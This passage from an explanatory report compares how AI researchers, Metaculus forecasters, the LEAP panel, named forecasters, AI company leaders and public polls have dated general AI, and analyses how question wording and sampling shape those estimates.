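TechSpot described AAAI's result as a sign of "growing skepticism", but a single survey can't show growth. The available questions about method differ in almost every respect:

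| Survey | Asked in | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | HLMI, as good as a typical human in most professions | Almost a third chose methods not yet known among the likely main contributors |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | Practically any important NLP problem | 17% thought scaling existing techniques would be enough |
| AAAI | 2024–25 | AGI, with no fixed meaning | 76% thought scaling current approaches unlikely to succeed |
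| Cybernews | 2026 | AGI, at the level of a well-trained person | 52.4% thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough |

In the last two rows, the share of doubters drops from 76% to 52% in less than two years, but the surveys reached different people and offered different answers, so doubt may have fallen a lot or not at all. AAAI's respondents rated how likely current methods were to succeed, while Cybernews's could choose a middle answer, that current methods might be sufficient. A researcher who gives current methods a 30% chance could have chosen "unlikely" in AAAI's survey and "might be sufficient" in Cybernews's. If everyone who chose that middle answer would have chosen "unlikely" in AAAI's survey, the share of doubters in 2026 would be 78.6%, slightly more than AAAI found.

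None of these questions has been repeated with a comparable sample, so the surveys can't show whether researchers' confidence in current methods has risen or fallen since 2012. The shift in ESPAI's forecast to a date 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 doesn't show this either. Researchers may have gained confidence in LLMs after ChatGPT, or they may have expected the money and talent it attracted to produce better methods sooner.

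Even an exact repeat of the survey question would be flawed, because "current approaches" means something different each year. In 2022 it meant models that answered at once, while by 2026 it included agents that reason at length and use software tools. If the field kept adding new ideas to its systems, three-quarters of researchers could correctly say every year until general AI arrived that current approaches were insufficient. To measure a change of mind, a survey would have to describe one method and keep asking about it after the field had moved on.

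## How have forecasters and AI company leaders revised their dates?

Forecasters can revise their dates at any time, so their records show changes that a survey every year or two would miss. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected dates for general AI moved much closer between 2020 and 2023. They have since moved back and forth by a year or two, mostly getting later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Several people who publish forecasts under their own names revised their dates in the same way. The LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters, who use a much more demanding definition, still give dates near the middle of the century.

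### Two questions on Metaculus

Anyone can enter a probability forecast on Metaculus and change it at any time, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast. Many of the AGI dates that people quote come from two of its questions. The one with easier criteria, about "weakly general" AI, opened in January 2020, and the stricter one, about the "first general AI system", opened that August.

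The easier question was originally called *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It asks for a single system that can do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell the machine from a human by conversing with both;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
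- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified rather than a bundle of separate programs, so that it can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

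According to The Decoder, the stricter question requires a system to pass a harder Turing test, show expert knowledge in many fields, and control a robot well enough to assemble a car from instructions or a demonstration. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes this definition as too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The robotics requirement could delay the date beyond the point when AI can do most remote jobs. But a system might also meet the definition and still be unable to do those jobs, because nothing in it requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas.

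| Forecast made in | Easier question, median | Stricter question, median |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2032 (in August) | about 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2024 | – | 2031 |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

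The 2021 and 2022 readings come from users who quoted them at the time. For the stricter question, the 2020 and December 2024 figures come from 80,000 Hours, and the February 2024 figure comes from Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared forecasts of advanced AI.

Most of the fall in Metaculus's stricter date had happened by 2023, when The Decoder reported a median of October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year earlier. Metaculus users moved their date about twice as far as the researchers ESPAI surveyed did between 2022 and 2023. The Metaculus median then stayed in the early 2030s for the next three years.

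The easier date was erratic from the start. It moved 15 years later in a little over a year, then 19 years earlier in the next. Part of this movement may reflect changes in who was forecasting. In one month in spring 2022, when the median was falling quickly, the number of people forecasting on the question rose from 284 to 354, and the newcomers may have expected AGI sooner than the others. Because Metaculus does not hold its group of forecasters fixed, a change in its median, like a change between surveys of different people, may not mean that individuals changed their minds. 80,000 Hours also says that Metaculus users seem unusually interested in AI.

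### Why the easier date moved later

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028, even though AI systems improved quickly over the same period. Most of the change probably comes from the passing of time rather than a loss of confidence among forecasters.

In August 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance by January 9, 2026, a 50% chance by April 19, 2027, and a 75% chance by June 5, 2030. That forecast put a little under 40% of its probability on dates before late July 2026, when the question was still open. Removing that share and rescaling the rest moves the median to about the middle of 2029. This estimate is rough because it requires guessing the shape of the curve between three known points, and it assumes that no existing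 system will later be found to have qualified. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, so forecasters moved their date later by less than the passage of time alone would have implied.

The stricter question supports this explanation. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave only a 25% chance by November 2027, so much less of their probability was on dates that passed over the following year. The median date moved back by just three months. If forecasters had become generally more doubtful about AI, it should have moved much further.

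The easier question is also hard to settle for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. A judge can often expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something its maker has trained it to refuse. The prize has not provided a ruling either, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

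In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted three of the four criteria as reportedly met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. However, a single model must meet all four criteria. The SAT condition is also hard to meet, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably read more than ten SAT exams. AI companies also have little commercial reason to train a model on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forecasters therefore have to predict when someone will choose to demonstrate all four abilities in one system, and whether the question's author and two experts, who rule on disputed cases, will accept the demonstration.

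By October 26, 2026, the median for the easier question had moved nearly a year earlier again, to September 3, 2027, and the median for the stricter question had moved almost two years earlier, to November 8, 2030. This is better evidence of a real change of opinion than the previous shift in the easier question's date, because both dates moved earlier even though the passage of time tends to push forecasts later. A quarter of the probability for weakly general AI was on dates before September 23, 2026, which had already passed. Some users may not have updated old forecasts. Others may believe that a suitable system already exists, because the question uses the date when a system's abilities first became public, even if the ruling comes later.

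### The LEAP panel in spring 2026

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and used a strict definition covering every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. These dates are more than 15 years later than the Metaculus median for the "first general AI system". The difference comes partly from the definition and partly from who was asked, and the published results do not separate the two.

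The Forecasting Research Institute presented the wave as an update of timelines, but it gave no earlier answers to the AGI question for comparison. It did measure twice how much impact AI was expected to have on society by 2040, using Nate Silver's scale. On that scale, level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity; level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

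| Group answering both times | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. One level is the difference between electricity and agriculture, so a person's forecast could change considerably and still count as stable. The level respondents considered most likely changed more visibly. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

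The panel also forecast the length of software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. For eight-hour tasks, the experts gave 2030, the superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes. The forecasters had expected roughly that much progress to take more than eight months, and it took 18 days. METR's result suggests that the panel was too cautious about the near term, though a surprise on a software benchmark doesn't refute a date of 2050 for all non-physical work.

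### A disputed 23%

The questionnaire for LEAP's first wave, in 2025, described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid scenario a 23% chance. People quoted the 23% figure as the experts' probability of very fast progress.

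Critics pointed out in November 2025 that the questionnaire had asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, not how probable each scenario was. An answer of 23% for "rapid" could come from someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it and that another scenario will get more votes. It could also come from someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it. The closest of the three scenarios also might not come true as described.

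The institute accepted this objection and changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Another objection, still unresolved, was that the slow scenario already included AI that could do much of the work of a research assistant or a customer service agent, which left no option for respondents who expected less. A defender of the survey replied that respondents had given the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them apparently didn't think it set the minimum too high. The critic answered that the wording may have affected those answers, so they can't be used to rule out such an effect. The critic is right, and the obvious test would be to ask again with a fourth, slower scenario.

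For the spring 2026 AGI question, respondents estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. They are still forecasting other people's opinions, and a panel of skeptics might not agree until years after a system had met the definition.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about AGI before LEAP, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, some of them experts on AI and others on long-term risks in general. They gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm, by certain years, that AGI exists. Convergence Analysis lists the median answers from the final round:

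| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| General risk experts | 10% | 48% | 90% |

The earliest of these forecasts is for 2030, but 80,000 Hours says the superforecasters' predictions about growth in the computing power used to train AI have already proved wrong. It adds that the superforecasters lacked expertise in AI and answered before ChatGPT was released.

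In 2022 the superforecasters thought AGI by 2050 was less than half as likely as the AI experts did. LEAP's figures for 2026 imply about a 40% chance by 2047 among superforecasters and about 40% by 2050 among experts (half of 80% in each case). The difference between the groups had disappeared, almost entirely because the superforecasters' figure rose. The experts' figure fell slightly, but this doesn't show new doubt, since LEAP's definition is probably harder to satisfy than Bostrom's judgment. Some of the participants also differed between 2022 and 2026, so this comparison is weaker evidence of revision than LEAP's matched answers, but the superforecasters moved further than the experts in those answers too.

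Forecasters with good records on other subjects have disagreed widely about AGI. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely than the tournament's superforecasters, gave roughly a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. The superforecasters had given 1%. Samotsvety used the Metaculus definition of AGI, which may explain some of the difference, and its members may have studied AI because they already thought it important. The tournament's forecasters had less reason to favor an early date but also knew less about the technology.

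Forecasts for a single year are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group of forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Their median predictions for 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. This counts against the idea that people with early dates misread the pace of progress, although someone can predict next year's test scores well and still be decades wrong about when AI will do every job.

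### Forecasters who publish their revisions

In 2024 Ray Kurzweil still expected human-level AI in 2029, the year he had given in 1999. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for estimating how much computing power transformative AI would need, said in 2022 that such AI had an even chance of arriving by 2040, considerably earlier than she had forecast in 2020.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has moved his forecast for general AI both earlier and later. In early 2022 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. By the end of that year he had moved the date to 2027, where it remained in January 2025, and in February 2025 he moved it to 2028. Two months later his group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that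 the scenario's pace matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo, the lead author, expected progress to take about a year longer than the scenario showed.

The AI Futures Project now tracks a milestone called the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone could arrive well before general AI. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported that Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

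In a later update that year, the AI Futures Project brought its dates slightly nearer again and explained a simple version of its reasoning. If AI makes programmers u times as fast as they would be without it, the forecasters assume that the gain, u − 1, doubles at regular intervals. The time until an automated coder is then:

months = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here d is the doubling time in months and U is the speedup at which the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo estimated a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speedup of 20. The gain, which is the speedup minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

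The present speedup is uncertain. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overrate it, while a METR study found a speedup factor of only 1.04 to 1.2. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months. An error in the doubling time could matter more, since a doubling time of ten months would lengthen the wait to 42 months. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues until programmers are no longer needed, which is what a skeptic would dispute.

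The group also compares events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It estimates that AI has progressed 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group deserves credit for checking, but it is judging its own predictions, and it dropped some expired ones from the latest comparison. It also acknowledges misses, such as the prediction that the Chinese government would have consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

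All three forecasters adjust the model's answer. Brendan Halstead, the third, thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. He did the same with the model behind *AI 2027*, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own median was 2030, and he now thinks his date looks better. The group's earlier materials implied that its dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, although some of the forecasters were assuming none. Starting with the later update, their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Someone who agreed with them about the technology but expected regulation could reasonably give a later year.

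Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts people who have published at least two precise forecasts for roughly the point when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were among those who moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. FutureSearch concedes that some of the forecasters' definitions fit only with "a bit of a stretch", and its chart rounds the times when forecasts were made to four points.

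The podcast host Rob Wiblin followed the same reversals in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, which describes how early dates became popular after the first reasoning models, then gave way in the second half of the year to dates later than those common before the models. Opinion turned again while he was finishing his research. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called the first account perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published", because programmers had meanwhile found that coding agents could complete substantial projects on their own.

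When so many people revise their dates in the same direction, they may be responding correctly to the same news, or they may be influencing one another. The creator of the FutureSearch chart admitted that he felt he knew which way he would revise his own forecast next. He saw this as a warning sign, because a forecaster who has taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to guess the direction of the next revision. Any reason to expect a revision is already a reason to make it.

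### What company leaders have said

Leaders of AI companies have mostly given earlier and less precise dates than the panels. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 there would be systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. If FutureSearch has classified his later statements correctly, Amodei pushed his date back before the end of 2025.

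Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That October he forecast a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to a TechCrunch headline. It is unclear whether this revised his earlier forecast, because an AI that can do research might still be unable to do most other jobs.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. In August 2025 he thought something one could reasonably call AGI might arrive in five to ten years (2030 to 2035), "possibly the lower end of that". He meant a system with all human cognitive abilities. Amodei's "almost all humans at almost all things" allows exceptions, so the two may disagree less about progress than their dates suggest.

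Some of these deadlines have passed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. He named no test for this, so his supporters and critics can still argue about whether the prediction came true.

### Incentives and inside knowledge

Company leaders have reasons to give early dates. 80,000 Hours points out that people who run AI companies are selected for optimism about AI, and that they want to promote their work and raise money. Investors will pay more for a share in a company that may soon automate most office work than in one that may do so in 2060.

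One way to test whether AI company leaders believe their public forecasts is to compare them with their companies' plans. A reader who commented on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Anthropic was projecting $34.5 billion in revenue for 2027, and OpenAI $100 billion to $120 billion for 2029, while Microsoft was already earning about $250 billion a year. On this view, a company that expected to have AGI by 2027 should project more. But companies may be slow to adopt AGI, and its developers may capture little of the value it creates. Anthropic's projection also turned out to be far too low. Wiblin reports that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year by May 2026. The projections are fair evidence that Anthropic's planners were more cautious than its chief executive, though its actual revenue was closer to what the chief executive's view implied.

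The argument for listening to AI company leaders is that they see systems before anyone else does. 80,000 Hours says they have the best view of the next generation of AI and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It guesses that progress will take longer than they expect, but perhaps only by a few years.

Anthropic began using its Mythos Preview model internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it on April 7. Its staff may also know of promising experiments that will take longer to become products. This early view should help them forecast the coming year, but it offers little evidence about whether the last obstacles to general AI will be overcome in 2028 or 2045. Incentives probably distort the more distant forecasts most, because nobody can check them soon.

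Working in the AI industry does not seem to make a large difference to people's forecasts. The first three waves of the LEAP panel allowed comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts on questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel could have missed a difference confined to the companies that build the most advanced systems.

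## How near does the public think general AI is?

In polls between 2017 and 2023, the public expected general AI decades sooner than researchers did. In two surveys from 2026, the public expected slower progress than experts or AI company staff. Part of this reversal is probably real, since researchers moved their forecasts much earlier in the intervening years. But most of the earlier questions were about general AI in broad or undefined terms, while the later ones were about particular achievements. Wording strongly affects the answers of people who have never had to think about the subject.

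### Two polls before ChatGPT

For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Toby Walsh surveyed AI researchers, roboticists and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for a general audience. In January and February 2017, he asked them when a computer would match or beat an ordinary person at most jobs. The median reader gave this a 50% chance by 2039, compared with 2061 for the AI researchers. Readers gave it a 10% chance by 2026, compared with 2035 for the researchers. The two groups differed most in how sure they were that it would happen within a few decades, with readers giving it a 90% chance by 2060 and researchers by 2109.

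These readers were not typical of the public. According to Walsh, 85% had a degree, 40% reported an income of at least $100,000 a year, and only 11% were 65 or older. He recruited them through an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. The article also discussed the jobs that machines might take over. People who finish such an article and then complete a questionnaire on 70 occupations are probably more impressed by AI than most people are. The readers' median date almost matches the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom got from a pool dominated by people committed to general AI, and self-selection may explain both results.

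The readers' answers were consistent with each other. On average, they thought 36.5 of the 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, while the AI researchers chose 31.1. People who thought more occupations were at risk also tended to give earlier dates for machines doing most professions. Walsh concluded that researchers might need to dampen public expectations, because earlier disappointments with AI had led to funding cuts.

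*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a June 2018 YouGov survey of a more representative group, 2,000 American adults. Zhang and Dafoe defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of existing by 2028. A year later, AI researchers surveyed by Zhang and other colleagues with a similar definition gave it a 50% chance by 2060.

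So Walsh's result probably wasn't due only to his unusual readers. A median near 50% is hard to interpret, though, because some people answer "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Few of the 2,000 adults YouGov surveyed can have had a forecast in mind beforehand. Researchers' answers also vary with the form of the question, as ESPAI has shown, but most researchers have at least worked with the systems they are making predictions about.

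### AGI in two years, human-level AI in five

The best-known early dates from the public come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, an American research group, began in 2021. Its main subject is sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pain and pleasure. The typical respondent expected sentient AI sooner in 2023 than in 2021, and the median estimate in 2023 was five years away. A sentient machine need not be very intelligent, so this change is not evidence about general AI, although many respondents may have thought of the two together.

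Between May and July 2023 the Sentience Institute ran an additional survey of 1,099 US adults. The median forecasts were two years until artificial general intelligence, five years until human-level AI and five years until superintelligence.

This order makes little sense by the definitions researchers use. A general AI, able to do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, would already be at about the human level, so it couldn't arrive three years before human-level AI. The Sentience Institute deliberately gave no definitions because it wanted to record what people already understood by the terms. Many respondents probably took "general" to mean "good for many purposes". In the summer of 2023, someone who had seen ChatGPT write a poem, a recipe and a computer program could reasonably think that such a system was close.

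Metaculus forecasts support this reading. The public's estimate of two years put AGI in mid-2025. According to the Sentience Institute, the Metaculus forecast in December 2023 was that "weakly general" AI would arrive in March 2026 and the stricter "first general AI system" in August 2032. If the public had something like the weaker system in mind, its estimate was within a year of the forecast.

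The public's date for human-level AI is harder to explain away. Their estimate of five years from 2023 gives 2028, while the researchers who answered ESPAI that autumn gave HLMI an even chance by 2047. ESPAI's definition is strict, and a member of the public might call a machine "human-level" once it can hold a conversation and pass exams. But 19 years is a large gap, and Zhang and Dafoe found a larger one in 2018 with a definition that covered almost all economically relevant work.

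The identical medians for human-level AI and superintelligence may not mean that respondents expected both to arrive at the same time. People tend to give round numbers when asked how many years something will take, and someone who thinks "fairly soon" is likely to write five. A median also doesn't show how each respondent ordered the three events. Some respondents may have put AGI last, as a researcher might, while others thought it had already arrived.

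Nobody can check the AIMS forecasts because the survey left its terms undefined. The median respondent's two-year forecast for AGI came due in 2025, but whether it was right depends on what that person meant by AGI. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave a year for an event that the survey described, so their forecast can be checked.

### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic. NDTV reported that 39% of them expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the 1,334 Anthropic employees who answered an internal poll that month. In September Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults, and the share rose to 44%. With random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the change would be about 1.4 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the five-point rise,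 though a difference in who answered could have contributed.

A Nobel-level discovery doesn't require general AI. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and can do little else. A respondent could expect more such prizes and still think general AI is a century away.

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* also reports how Anthropic's staff and the public answered when asked whether AI can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. About a quarter of each group thought that existing systems could already do it, but the groups disagreed about how soon AI would reach that point if it hadn't yet. About 90% of the staff expected AI to conduct research on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.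 If these figures include the people who thought AI could already do it, about 65% of the staff and 13% of the public thought it couldn't yet but would by 2027.

Anthropic asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of US adults thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of Anthropic's staff. The public is divided even about individual tasks, with large groups answering "already" and "never", so the median answer may represent very few people.

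TecnoAndroid argues that privileged access to new models can't explain the gap, because it would have made the staff more impressed by today's AI too. This is only partly convincing, because watching successive models improve would affect the staff's view of the pace of progress more than their view of today's AI. But the staff, like company leaders, may also have been unusually optimistic about AI before they joined, and may stand to gain if others share their optimism. A poll can't separate what they have learned at work from what they believed when they applied.

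The staff's jobs also differ from those of most Americans. On average, the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, people in repair, production and transport jobs gave the lowest figures, which is reasonable, since chatbots can't do physical work. But Americans in computing, engineering and science expected only 33%, or 40% if they used AI regularly, so the type of job explains at most a small part of the gap.

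TecnoAndroid reports that 56% of Americans who regularly used AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of people who had never tried it. Using AI may have raised people's expectations, or people with high expectations may have been quicker to start using it. Either way, an online poll that misses people who seldom go online will probably overstate how fast the public expects AI to progress.

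The public's answers were not uniformly skeptical. Anthropic's researchers calculated the economic growth rate for 2030 that the answers implied, and IT之家 gives the medians as 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff, compared with actual US growth of 2.2% in the previous year. Few economists would call 5.4% a cautious forecast, but many respondents probably didn't know what growth rate is normal or realize that their answers implied this one.

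### What happens to "never"

The large "never" groups make poll results depend on how those answers are counted, which matters less in most surveys of researchers. If 40 of 100 adults expect some achievement within five years, 30 expect it later and 30 say never, a pollster can truthfully report that only 40% expect it within five years, which sounds skeptical. But an analyst who leaves out the "never" answers, as Müller and Bostrom did, has 70 people left, 40 of whom expect it within five years. The median is then under five years, which makes it sound as though the public expects the achievement soon.

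People who answer "already" pose the opposite problem, because counting them as zero years pulls the median closer, while leaving them out pushes it further away. Public polls that report the share of people expecting something by a given year, such as Morning Consult's, therefore tend to look more skeptical than polls that report a median wait, even if respondents have the same opinions.

### Does AI already think as well as people?

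In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens to compare AI's current ability to think with that of various people. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports that 33% said AI thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The four-point gap between "better" and "worse" is within the poll's margin of error. More respondents said AI was better than humans at factual questions than said it was worse (44% to 18%), but more said it was worse at questions that need creativity (37% to 25%).

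In YouGov's survey, 58% of respondents rated AI at least equal to the average person at thinking. This doesn't show that most Americans believe AGI exists. An AI could reason better than most people in a conversation and still be unable to run an office for a month, and YouGov didn't ask about that.

YouGov found that 52% thought AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 51% thought it was better than Joe Biden, with each party's supporters more likely to rank AI above the other party's politicians. AI led Democrats in general by 13 points and Republicans by 15, but led the average person by only four. The extra points evidently came from people's opinions of the other party rather than their opinions of AI.

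How respondents interpret a single word can affect survey results just as much. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and about 75% rated AI at least as good as humans at research, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Nine months later, only about a quarter of Americans thought that AI could plan, conduct and publish a scientific study. Opinion is unlikely to have fallen that far while AI was improving, so most people in the earlier survey probably took "research" to mean looking things up.

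YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked in November 2026 whether AI will be able to solve problems "that the best human mathematicians can’t". The question gave no date, so a "yes" doesn't show how soon the respondent expects this to happen. The poll also came a month after Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics, and then several hundred other open problems. Someone who answered "no" after such reports may have doubted the claims, may not have heard of them, or may have believed that mathematicians would eventually have solved the problems themselves.

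No American survey series seems to ask the public when AI will match human intelligence and keep the wording fixed, which makes changes in opinion much harder to see. ESPAI does this for researchers. YouGov, Pew and Gallup have all polled the public on AI often, but mostly about how people use it and how they feel about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a suitable method, with the same core questions in February–March and June–July 2026 and about 1,300 people from a randomly recruited panel each time, but it too is about attitudes toward AI. Adding one question with a definition and a date to such a survey every year would show more about how near the public thinks general AI is than dozens of separate polls.

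### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is thinner. About seven in ten of Walsh's readers lived outside the United States, half of them in Australia, so Americans alone do not account for the early dates given in 2017. But he combined everyone's answers and had no representative sample from any country.

The research company Ipsos has repeatedly asked people in about 30 countries when AI will affect their daily lives, though this question doesn't concern general AI. In 2022, 60% of respondents expected products and services using AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 66% did. The share who said such products made them nervous rose from 39% to 52% over the same period. The six-point rise in expectations is only indirect evidence about AGI, because people can expect a great deal from a better search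 engine or a bank chatbot without thinking machines will soon do every job. Ipsos also surveyed a slightly different set of countries each time.

### What newspapers can show

Because polls on AI are scarce before 2017, researchers have used press coverage as a substitute. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They paid online workers to judge whether each paragraph that mentioned AI was optimistic or pessimistic and which hopes and fears it raised. Coverage of AI increased sharply after 2009, and optimistic paragraphs consistently outnumbered pessimistic ones. Worries about losing control of AI and about its effects on jobs grew in the later years, as did hopes for its use in medicine and education.

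The study is good evidence of what readers of one newspaper encountered, but despite its title, it did not measure what they believed. Editors choose stories partly because they are surprising, and an article on a new program is likely to quote the people who built it. Readers may also discount what they read, or get their ideas from films instead. An optimistic article also need not treat general AI as near. For example, a report that software can detect cancer in a scan is optimistic about AI but has no bearing on when a machine will be able to do everything a doctor does.

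An increase in fear about losing control of AI is slightly more relevant, since a journalist who discusses the danger must at least consider powerful AI possible. But coverage could have grown because well-known people started talking about the danger, even if readers hadn't changed their minds about when general AI would arrive. Newspaper coverage therefore can't fill the gap in polling before 2017.

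### Near, fast and unwelcome

People's feelings about AI are much better documented than their forecasts, and news reports often confuse the two. In September 2026, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, that AI is developing too fast. Someone can hold that view without ever expecting general AI, for example because they think companies are putting chatbots into schools too quickly.

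In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 49% thought AI development was too fast, only 2.5% thought it was too slow, and 63% favored banning general AI that is smarter than humans. The same sample expected superintelligence in five years, so in the population as a whole, expecting it soon clearly did not mean approving of it. The institute suggests that people who expect such systems soon will be more willing to support laws on AI. That is plausible, but people can also support a ban because they think the technology is so far off that banning it would have no downside.

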